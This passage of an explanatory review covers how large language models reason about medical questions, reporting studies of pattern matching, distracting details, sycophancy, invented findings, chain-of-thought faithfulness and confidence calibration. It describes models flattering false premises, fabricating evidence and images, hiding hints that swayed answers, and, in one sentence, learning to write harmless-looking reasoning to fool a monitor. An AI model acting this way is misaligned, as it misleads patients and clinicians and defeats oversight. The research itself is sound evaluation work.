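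Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested directly for this kind of matching. They took questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option, "Reassurance" in one case, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the altered questions. The patient and the findings stayed the same, so a model that worked out the answer from the findings should have noticed that no other option fitted. The researchers prompted every model to reason step by step.

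All six models did worse. The two reasoning models fell the least, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points, and Llama-3.3-70B fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Pattern matching is the most natural explanation for the lower scores, but the altered questions are also harder in a way that has little to do with medicine. Someone who vaguely remembers that reassurance is right can pick it from a list, whereas choosing "None of the other answers" requires enough confidence to reject every alternative. Physicians might lose points too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any. This added difficulty does not explain the gap between the two groups of models as easily. Asking for steps did not protect the ordinary models, while those with reasoning training held up much better, although they may also have differed from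 the others in size or training data.

### Distracting details and mistaken requests

Examination questions rarely contain irrelevant details, but a patient with chest pain may also mention his new kitchen and his daughter's wedding. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, added ten medically irrelevant sentences to each of 512 diagnostic cases and removed the answer options. A clinician reviewed a tenth of the cases and agreed that none of the additions should affect the diagnosis.

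Adding ten irrelevant sentences to a case lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from 38.9% to 29.5%. A single one lowered it by more than three points. When Cai and colleagues replaced the ten sentences with blank space of the same length, accuracy stayed at 39.0%, so the drop came from the sentences' meaning rather than the added length. Scattering the sentences through the case lowered accuracy more than grouping them in one block. Large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost much less accuracy, which suggests that merely irrelevant text is becoming less of a problem.

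Contradictory or emotional information may be harder for models to handle. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on altered cases. GPT-5 abandoned a previously correct judgement in five of 40 cases with contradictory information, while the other three models stayed correct. All four recognised the most urgent problem equally well, so the weakness did not affect every task.

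Friends and relatives can also sway the advice. Researchers gave ChatGPT Health, the consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, 60 written cases in 16 variations each. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's summary of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. When a friend or relative in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation were about 12 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 37, but even the lower figure would matter to a patient whose family dismisses the symptoms.

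Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what the user says or seems to want, even when it is wrong. A model can do this even if it gives the right fact when asked. In one test, researchers asked models to write a letter urging patients to switch from a brand-name medicine to its generic version to avoid side effects. The switch could not help because the two are the same drug. The leading models had correctly identified them as the same, but still wrote the letter every time. Here the reasoning fails because it starts from the user's false premise and looks for ways to support it. Hint tests use the same tendency by putting a suggested answer in the question and checking whether the model reports that the hint influenced it.

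Training may contribute to this, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and a developer who trains a model on users' ratings can end up rewarding agreement. A clinician who writes "this is obviously viral, explain why antibiotics won't help" will probably get a convincing argument, even if the patient has bacterial pneumonia.

### Inventing the missing evidence

A model may invent evidence for a conclusion when the real evidence is missing. Yang and colleagues found fabricated content in 685 of 1,876 answers about the gastrointestinal cases, often details that supported the model's diagnosis. The share ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For most of the models, answers with fabricated content were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. The fabricated details therefore often made a correct diagnosis look better supported than it was,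 and checking the diagnosis alone would not have revealed them.

Images make this easier to test because a researcher can remove them. Microsoft researchers did so in *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), describes 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%.

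| Model | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

The first three models did far better without the image than they would have by guessing, perhaps partly because they had seen some of these public questions in training. They also seem to have used the answer options as clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. Its score with the image rose to 90.9%, because the new options made the questions easier.

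In another test, the researchers kept the question and swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy on these 40 questions dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a model that relied on the image should have changed its answer more often. The researchers also found that the models' explanations sometimes described features that weren't in the image. When a model misread something early on, its later steps reinforced the mistake more often than they corrected it.

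In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images they had not supplied, as a patient might ask about a photo that failed to upload. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, across medical and other subjects. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time when given the extra instructions common in tests of AI models.

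The invented images also tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common replies, but diseases together outnumbered it, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. If a patient's skin photo never arrived, the model could therefore describe a cancer in detail.

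Reading the chain would not help that patient, because the descriptions looked the same whether or not there was an image. To show how well a model can score using text alone, Asadi and colleagues took a small model that cannot process images and trained it on a public set of chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat the leading models and scored more than ten percentage points higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

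A later experiment shows that the problem found in the stress test has persisted. The stress test's results could fairly be considered out of date, because newer models had replaced those in the preprint by the time *Nature Medicine* published it, and the preprint itself found that newer models did somewhat better under stress than older ones. The later experiment, *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 on 40 real chest X-rays. It paired each X-ray with two computer-generated photographs of the same imaginary person. One showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, and the other showed something harmless or unrelated that looked similar, such as ordinary acne in place of chickenpox.

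Even when the models saw only the photograph, they reported medically important findings that weren't there in 25% to 37.5% of the unrelated photographs. When they also saw the X-ray, this rose to between 45% and 57.5%. The increase was clear for Claude and GPT-6, but Gemini's smaller increase could have been chance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, correctly described a birthmark when it saw the photograph alone, but called it a bruise when it also saw an X-ray that suggested an injury. The model had drawn its conclusion from the X-ray and then found evidence for it in the photograph.

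These rates do not predict how often this happens in a clinic, because Banerjee and colleagues chose photographs that would be easy to confuse. When the two images did belong together, the X-ray reduced the number of real signs missed across the three models. Using one finding to interpret another is part of good diagnosis, but it can cause errors when the patient has two unrelated conditions, or when something harmless, such as yellow nail polish, looks like a sign of disease.

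### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

When Moëll and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 questions, its reasoning chains averaged 8,118 characters for the seven wrong answers and 3,648 for the 93 right ones. They suggest treating chains under about 5,000 characters as more trustworthy. But they chose that cut-off from the same 100 questions, with only seven errors to go on, so it needs testing on new cases before anyone relies on it as a measure of confidence.

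The difference also doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because models both write more and make more mistakes on hard questions. A doctor who spends an hour on a baffling case is more likely to be wrong than one who spends two minutes on a sore throat, but spending less time on the baffling case wouldn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

To find harmful overthinking, researchers have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions. Gu and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from low to high on a set of medical image questions. The gains were small and inconsistent, but the extra reasoning did no clear harm. Zhan and colleagues, however, found signs of harm from long chains in a small model, as did Wu and colleagues in a comparison on clinical texts.

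One of DeepSeek R1's errors may be an example of overthinking. The case was a five-week-old baby, born early, with a heart murmur. The model correctly identified a blood vessel near the heart that should have closed after birth, and noted that the drug indomethacin can close it. After further reasoning about the baby's age and feeding, it concluded that the drug was no longer suitable and chose surgery. The reviewers would have tried the drug first because the baby was stable. A shorter chain might have stopped at the right answer, although nobody reran the question to check.

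A long chain of reasoning is better evidence of a hard question than of harm from the length itself. The evidence that length does harm comes mainly from small models and from tasks where the answer is already in the text. For a difficult diagnosis, forcing a strong reasoning model to be brief could remove the steps in which it would have caught a mistake.

### What training rewards

Training that rewards only correct final answers would likely produce some of these habits. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I can't tell". If its best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, which is more than it would get for admitting doubt, even when *p* is only 0.05. Training on this rule therefore favours a definite answer to every question, including those where a careful doctor would ask for another test.

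If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about a rash usually does less harm than a wrong guess about chest pain.

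Medical tests often use the scoring rule without a penalty for wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the questions with missing images, the lowest score in the table, because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the safest response available, yet GPT-4o scored far below blind guessing. Gu and colleagues also tried replacing one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's score without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, so it seems to have eliminated "Unknown" as a wrong option instead of using it to decline. These results concern how researchers score models and don't prove that training caused the guessing. But a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will also reward guessing.

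The same kind of reward can even strengthen bad steps. When a chain ends in the right answer, training makes the whole chain more likely, so a false rule such as "indigestion never causes nausea" becomes slightly more common each time it happens to lead to the right diagnosis. When the answer is wrong, training also penalizes the sound steps. Developers can reward individual steps instead, but then a person or another model has to judge whether each step is medically correct.

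## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reader can judge whether a chain of reasoning is medically sound, but can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In the invented case of the woman with chest tightness, only a second run without her sister's opinion showed that the opinion had changed the answer. Jiang and colleagues argue that no checklist applied to the text can measure faithfulness, because the text doesn't establish why the model wrote it. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something, such as the information given to the model, and see whether the reasoning and the answer change too.

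### How the tests work

The question can influence a model's answer through the written reasoning, when the model writes down a finding and then uses it. It can also influence the answer directly, because the question is still in the input when the model answers.

Perturbation tests change either the question or the chain. If a researcher changes a decisive symptom in the question, a faithful chain should reflect the change. If the researcher changes only a decisive step in the chain, the answer should change too. If a model switches to the suggested answer in a hint test, the hint caused the switch, and a complete explanation would include the hint.

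Barez and colleagues describe two 2023 studies that shaped later work on this question. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues edited the chain of reasoning by cutting it short, rewording it, or adding mistakes. In one example, they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

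An unchanged answer like that one is hard to interpret because the model may have ignored the step or reached 12 another way, such as from memory. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so when one fails, another can still produce it. A changed answer can also mislead, because an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write and may simply confuse it.

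### Removing the evidence behind a step

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 MedQA examination questions to run both kinds of test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In the perturbation test, each model gave its answer with up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, with similar results for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the answer often does not depend on the steps.

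The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers removed the words from the question, not from the written reasoning, and the model answered the altered question afresh each time. The test therefore measures whether the answer needed a particular piece of evidence, not whether it depended on the written step.

In one of their own examples, a six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a careful doctor would not have changed the diagnosis either. As Jiang and colleagues point out, removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary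 step from one that repeats something still in the text.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. They compare the share of wrong answers that a removal corrected with the share of right answers that a removal spoiled. Because the models had given very few wrong answers, this comparison is weak evidence that the stated reasons made predictions worse overall.

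| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions first answered correctly | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Removals that spoiled a correct answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Questions first answered wrongly | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |

For ChatGPT-5, the removals corrected 31% of the eight answers that were initially wrong, or about two and a half, and reversed 5% of the 92 that were initially right, or between four and five. The net loss was larger for the other two models. The removals therefore did more harm than good overall, as one would expect if the evidence mattered at least a little. The higher rate of correction is unsurprising, because a model that gets a question wrong is often close to choosing another option, and a small disturbance may be enough to change its answer.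 The difference between the two rates was larger than chance would easily explain only for ChatGPT-5.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The hint test gave clearer results. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to 26%, 20% and 13% respectively. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 of the 100 cases, while ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did.

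Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was right, none of Claude's explanations mentioned it, possibly because nothing in the case conflicted with the hint.

Models are trained to use what the user tells them, so it is not very surprising that they follow a flat statement about which option is correct. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to justify, though the study's design may have exaggerated the problem. The prompt allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning, and the program that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" could have missed subtler references. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini may also have mentioned the hint in reasoning that their developers do not return. Even so, a clinician who pastes in a referral letter containing the wrong diagnosis and reads only the returned explanation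 might not be able to tell that the model relied on the letter.

The models were much less sensitive to the position of the answer. In an updated version of Turpin and colleagues' test, the correct answer was B in all three worked examples but a different letter in the new question. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but leaving it out isn't a fault if it had no effect on the answer. Newer models may no longer have this weakness, or exam questions may be too easy for them to reveal it.

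Real hints are usually less direct. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues wrote seven kinds of hint for 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions and collected about 189,000 responses from seven models. The hints included a user's opinion, an appeal to a clinical guideline, a highlighted option, a citation of a dubious source, and a reference to an answer the model had supposedly given before. Each kind came in two versions that favoured different options.

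Ji and colleagues define faithfulness narrowly, as the share of cases in which a model that switched to the suggested option mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. GPT-4o did so in 20% to 30% of cases, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, reached 84% on some hints. However, GPT-4o was better than the open models at resisting the hints. A hospital that chose a model only for its resistance to bad suggestions could therefore end up with one that rarely disclosed the suggestions it did follow.

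Whether a chain mentioned a hint depended as much on the kind of hint as on the model. Chains mentioned fewer than 10% of the hints that were built into structured information or that cited the model's own previous answer. An earlier answer could realistically influence a model, because it stays in the input as a patient adds new symptoms during a long conversation. In this test, though, the earlier answer rarely changed the final choice.

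Another language model classified whether each chain mentioned the hint, so the scores depend on its accuracy, although people checked a sample of its classifications. Ji and colleagues left OpenAI's o4-mini-high out of this measure because it often declined to write out its reasoning. They also found that more accurate models tended to do worse on a combined score for openness and resistance to hints, but with only seven models, this could easily be chance. Even a perfect score would cover only the hint, and as Barez and colleagues note, the other steps in the chain could still be unrelated to the answer.

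### What physicians and lay readers rated

Afolabi and colleagues also had the same three models write short replies to 30 questions that patients had posted on r/AskDocs, an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people scored all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, giving ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Their completeness scores varied more, from 4.19 for ChatGPT-5 to 2.98 for Gemini. The lay readers rated the models about equally trustworthy, with averages from 3.83 to 3.98. The ChatGPT-5 replies that physicians rated more accurate were somewhat harder for lay readers to understand. Lay readers tended to trust Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them more accurate, but for ChatGPT-5 trust and accuracy scores were unrelated.

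The panels were small, the lay readers were about 25 years old on average, and agreement within each group was only moderate. The physicians saw only the finished replies, so their scores can't measure faithfulness, although the paper treats them as if they do. They rated all three models almost equally for logical consistency, at 4.0 to 4.1, yet in the hint test Claude disclosed about half of the wrong hints and the other two almost none. The comparison is loose because the replies and the exam explanations were different texts, but it is consistent with the point that readers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone.

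### Changing the patient's details

In an August 2026 audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and collected about 364,000 responses. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea climbers get when they go up too fast. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote in its reasoning that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly chose it.

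The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. The model began its new chain by identifying the condition as acute mountain sickness, gave the same reasons as before and chose acetazolamide again. Doctors have used acetazolamide for the chronic illness too, so the answer is not absurd, but the reasoning was about the wrong condition.

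Xu and colleagues made thousands of such changes, altering the patient's age or sex, changing "mild" to "severe", or turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever". For each change, they recorded whether the new chain mentioned the altered detail and whether the answer changed. The table gives the results for 10,615 changes across 11 of the models.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
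|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

After 72.9% of the changes, the chain did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same, as in the mountain sickness case. This share is called the chain-decoupling rate. It was similar, at 74.3%, when a language model judged whether each chain had used the new detail in any form, so the rate does not depend much on exact wording.

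A faithful chain does not have to mention every detail, so a high chain-decoupling rate does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A doctor who is asked which vitamin prevents scurvy has no reason to mention that the patient is 75 and not 40. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions, and for 98.5% of them neither said that the correct answer had clearly changed. In most cases, then, the models were right, or at least not clearly wrong, to keep their answer. The rate counts a chain that omits an unimportant detail the same as one that describes the wrong illness, although only the second is plainly a fault.

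The 98.5% figure is generous because it includes questions that a clinician found ambiguous. The two clinicians agreed that the answer definitely stayed the same for only 60.4% of the questions. One of them also judged 26.9% of the alterations medically invalid. A program made the changes automatically, and swapping "woman" for "man" in a pregnancy case, for instance, would produce nonsense.

The cases where the answer changed are better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the altered detail made a difference and a complete explanation should have mentioned it. In the table, the answer changed in 19.5% of cases, and in about 85% of those (16.6 out of 19.5) the chain did not mention the detail. Some of these answers may have changed only because the models were unstable. Meditron-7B, which answered only 24% of the original questions correctly, accounts for a large share of the changed answers.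 But the pattern appears in all 11 models.

Such omissions can matter to patients. The clinicians also examined 75 changed answers, and both judged ten of them harmful. One of the ten changed from urgent to non-urgent when the patient's demographic details were changed, although the symptoms resembled sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the written reasoning does not mention that influence, a reader who sees only one version of the case cannot tell that it affected the answer.

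These results come from 11 small models. Nine are ordinary open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two are reasoning models with 8 billion. One of the reasoning models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had a lower decoupling rate of 50.9%, mainly because its answers changed more often without explanation. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they saved only the answers to the altered questions, so the 72.9% does not cover the chains of any commercial model.

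### Changing the chain itself

Altering the question shows whether the chain changes to match the new facts, but to test whether the answer depends on the chain, researchers have to alter the chain and keep the question the same. Xu and colleagues did this by cutting chains short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers and inserting an irrelevant sentence, then having the model continue from the altered text. Average accuracy hardly changed for the median model, and it stayed within 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. When nine of the models answered with no chain at all, the median model did better by 0.4 points.

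Xu and colleagues conclude from the three tests together that the chains are largely "decorative", meaning that they do not cause the final answer. This is a weaker claim than calling the chains unfaithful, which would also require them to misdescribe what did cause the answer. They accept that a decorative chain can still help a reader check the answer.

The paper's own figures suggest that even "decorative" is too strong for some of the models. Average accuracy can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Cutting the chain short changed 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, whereas replacing a few words with synonyms changed almost none, so the content of the chain must have mattered in at least some of those cases. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered without a chain, and a chain with no influence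 on the answer could hardly have lowered its score that much.

The alterations were also fairly mild. A model given only half of a reasoning chain can reread the question and write the missing steps. If researchers delete one of five reasons for a diagnosis, the other four still support it. A stronger test would reverse the finding that the answer depends on.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, edited the written reasoning of two small open models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They changed one clinical detail so that the reasoning implied a different answer. For example, if a model wrote that the heart on a chest X-ray looked enlarged and answered "yes" to a question about enlargement, they could change "enlarged" to "normal", which implied "no". They then put the edited text where the model's own reasoning would normally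 go and let the model finish. LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, respectively.

A model might follow altered text because it is reasoning from that text, or because it defers to any text it receives, which is closer to sycophancy. To separate the two, Bhowal and colleagues moved the same text into the prompt, with and without an instruction to trust it as evidence. MedGemma changed 55.9% of its answers with the instruction and 46.9% without it, so some of its compliance was deference. For LLaVA-Med, the instruction made no clear difference.

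They also varied the source to which the prompt attributed the altered finding. MedGemma changed its answer slightly more often for "a senior radiologist's note" than for a medical student's, while LLaVA-Med treated the two alike. LLaVA-Med adopted the altered finding in only 16.0% of cases when the prompt called it "your own earlier finding", compared with 73.5% when the text replaced its own reasoning. So a model can rely heavily on what it has just written but discount the same words when the prompt presents them as its earlier finding. A test that only quotes the reasoning back to the model could therefore badly underestimate how much the model relies on it.

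These results are good evidence that written reasoning sometimes affects a medical model's answer, but they don't generalize far. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only about 11 words and MedGemma's about 30, and most of the questions called for yes or no. Changing "enlarged" to "normal" in an 11-word chain comes close to giving the model the answer. The test also can't show why the model wrote "enlarged". The model may have reached "yes" from the image and then produced a finding to match.

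Some details in the reasoning influenced the answer much less than others. When the researchers swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med's answer changed to match in 17.2% of cases and MedGemma's in 47.4%. When they changed whether a finding was present, the answers followed in 86.0% and 74.3% of cases. The exact left-right figures are uncertain because only 29 and 38 questions, respectively, involved a side. But a radiologist who corrected the side in the reasoning could not count on the answer changing too, and mistakes about sides can lead surgeons to operate on the wrong one.

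### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has verified it by other means. Their main reason is that many parts of the network work at once, so a model may recall a fact while it matches a familiar pattern and calculates. A chain is a single line of sentences, so it can describe at most one of these processes and will usually leave out others that affected the answer.

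Reasoning training has reduced this gap but not eliminated it. In one set of hint tests that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable reasoning training. In another set, the rates were about 39% for R1 and about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rewarding models for how their written reasoning looks can widen the gap. When researchers made a monitor of that reasoning part of the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

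Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an unfaithful chain with an incomplete one. Any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so a chain can omit a hint without giving a false account. On questions that require several linked facts, they found that chains that failed the hint test often counted as faithful under other tests. In some models, more than half of the failed chains did. When they gave models a larger budget for answering, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. This matters for Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, which limited explanations to four sentences.

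Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer by changing what the model writes in its chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint. Suppose the sister's suspicion of a heart attack leads the model to write about sweating and diabetes, which it would otherwise have left out, and those findings lead it to recommend an ambulance. To check this, a researcher can delete the sister's opinion from the question but keep the chain the model wrote after reading it. If the model still recommends an ambulance, her opinion influenced the answer through the written reasons. If it goes back to the antacid, her opinion influenced the answer directly, and the written reasons don't explain the change.

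In the first case, the chain accurately describes the last stage of the decision but omits what prompted it. Whether that is enough depends on what the reader needs. A physician deciding about one patient can confirm the sweating and the diabetes, and both justify an ambulance, whatever prompted the model to suggest one. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model for thousands of patients needs to know that the same woman, without a nurse in the family, would have received an antacid, which the chain does not show.

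A chain that had no part in producing the answer can still serve as an argument for it, though not as evidence of how the model works. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying a similar case from its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is not faithful, but a doctor can still check it against the patient to verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues worry that the doctor will also trust the next diagnosis, when the copied case may not fit.

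People also give reasons that were not their real ones, and a doctor who acted on a hunch may write tidier reasoning in the notes. Barez and colleagues think it is still fair to hold models to a higher standard. Doctors answer to licensing bodies and leave records that others can use to question them. Researchers can also examine and alter a model's inner workings in ways that nobody could or should try on a doctor. These methods are expensive, however, and do not yet work well on the largest models.

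The strongest argument that written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer applies to hard problems. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the intermediate steps, those steps must be part of how it reaches the answer. Even then, the words may not mean what they appear to. Some models solve more problems when they produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering, so part of the benefit of writing out steps may come from the extra computation alone.

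Most of the medical tests, by contrast, used questions that models could probably answer without a written chain of reasoning. Xu and colleagues' models did about as well without a chain, and ChatGPT-5 answered more than 90% of the exam questions correctly, many of them probably from memory. A chain is most likely to play no part in producing the answer under these conditions. Managing a patient with several illnesses over many visits may depend much more on the written steps, but Jiang and colleagues found no test of faithfulness that used long patient records and free-text answers.

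## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A model that makes mistakes could still be safe to use if it reliably indicated which answers were likely to be wrong. A clinic could act on the confident answers and send the rest to a doctor. For this to work, the model's confidence has to match how often it is right and also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because a model can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

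### Measuring calibration

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of zero.

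The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.81. The model in the example scores 0.25, the same as if it had given 50% for every answer.

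Now suppose the same model had given all 200 answers a confidence of 62.5%. Since 125 of the 200 were right, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.234, but its confidence wouldn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. A third measure, the AUROC, captures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant 62.5% would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, while the badly calibrated original has 0.58.

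Models can report nearly the same confidence whether their answers are right or wrong. In one test of older models on medical questions, average confidence was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask it for a percentage. The model writes "90%" the same way it writes any other text, so the figure may reflect how people usually talk about confidence as much as the chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of this on general questions. Among ordinary chat models, 91.4% of the stated figures were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% among reasoning models. The figures also varied too little with the difficulty of the question.

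A model can answer medical questions more accurately than another but be worse at estimating how likely it is to be right. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (June 2026) reported that Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration. Medical training does not guarantee good calibration either. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test in which models divided 100% among four possible diagnoses, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and several models adapted for medicine or radiology had negative scores.

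A model's stated confidence can also fail to signal errors, including dangerous ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that stated confidence could not usefully separate right from wrong answers on image questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, though the two models tested were small. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), Shin, Park and colleagues found that most of the safety-critical errors from three older models came with a stated confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

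A model's confidence can also be estimated from the probability it computes for each token. If the answer is "B", a researcher can read off the probability of "B" instead of asking the model how confident it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, from August 2025, compared the two methods on 2,487 MedQA questions. Token probabilities gave a better Brier score for every model, but for GPT-4o, the best of them, the scores were close, at 0.09 against 0.10 (lower is better).

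A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is, which is not quite the same as how likely it is to be true. In a free-text answer, the probability is split between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", two names for the same diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) notes in its methods that a probability measured after the model has reasoned step by step also depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the model will give B a probability close to 1, whether or not the argument was good.

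A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree, since the random choice of tokens can make them vary. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (June 2026) tested this with 20 runs per case. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of answers that agreed with the majority had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the average stated confidence (0.168 against 0.216). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the majority share had a higher ECE than stated confidence (0.304 against 0.284), but a more refined measure of consistency had a slightly lower one (0.266). All these differences are uncertain because the margins of error were wide. Twenty runs also cost about twenty times as much as one.

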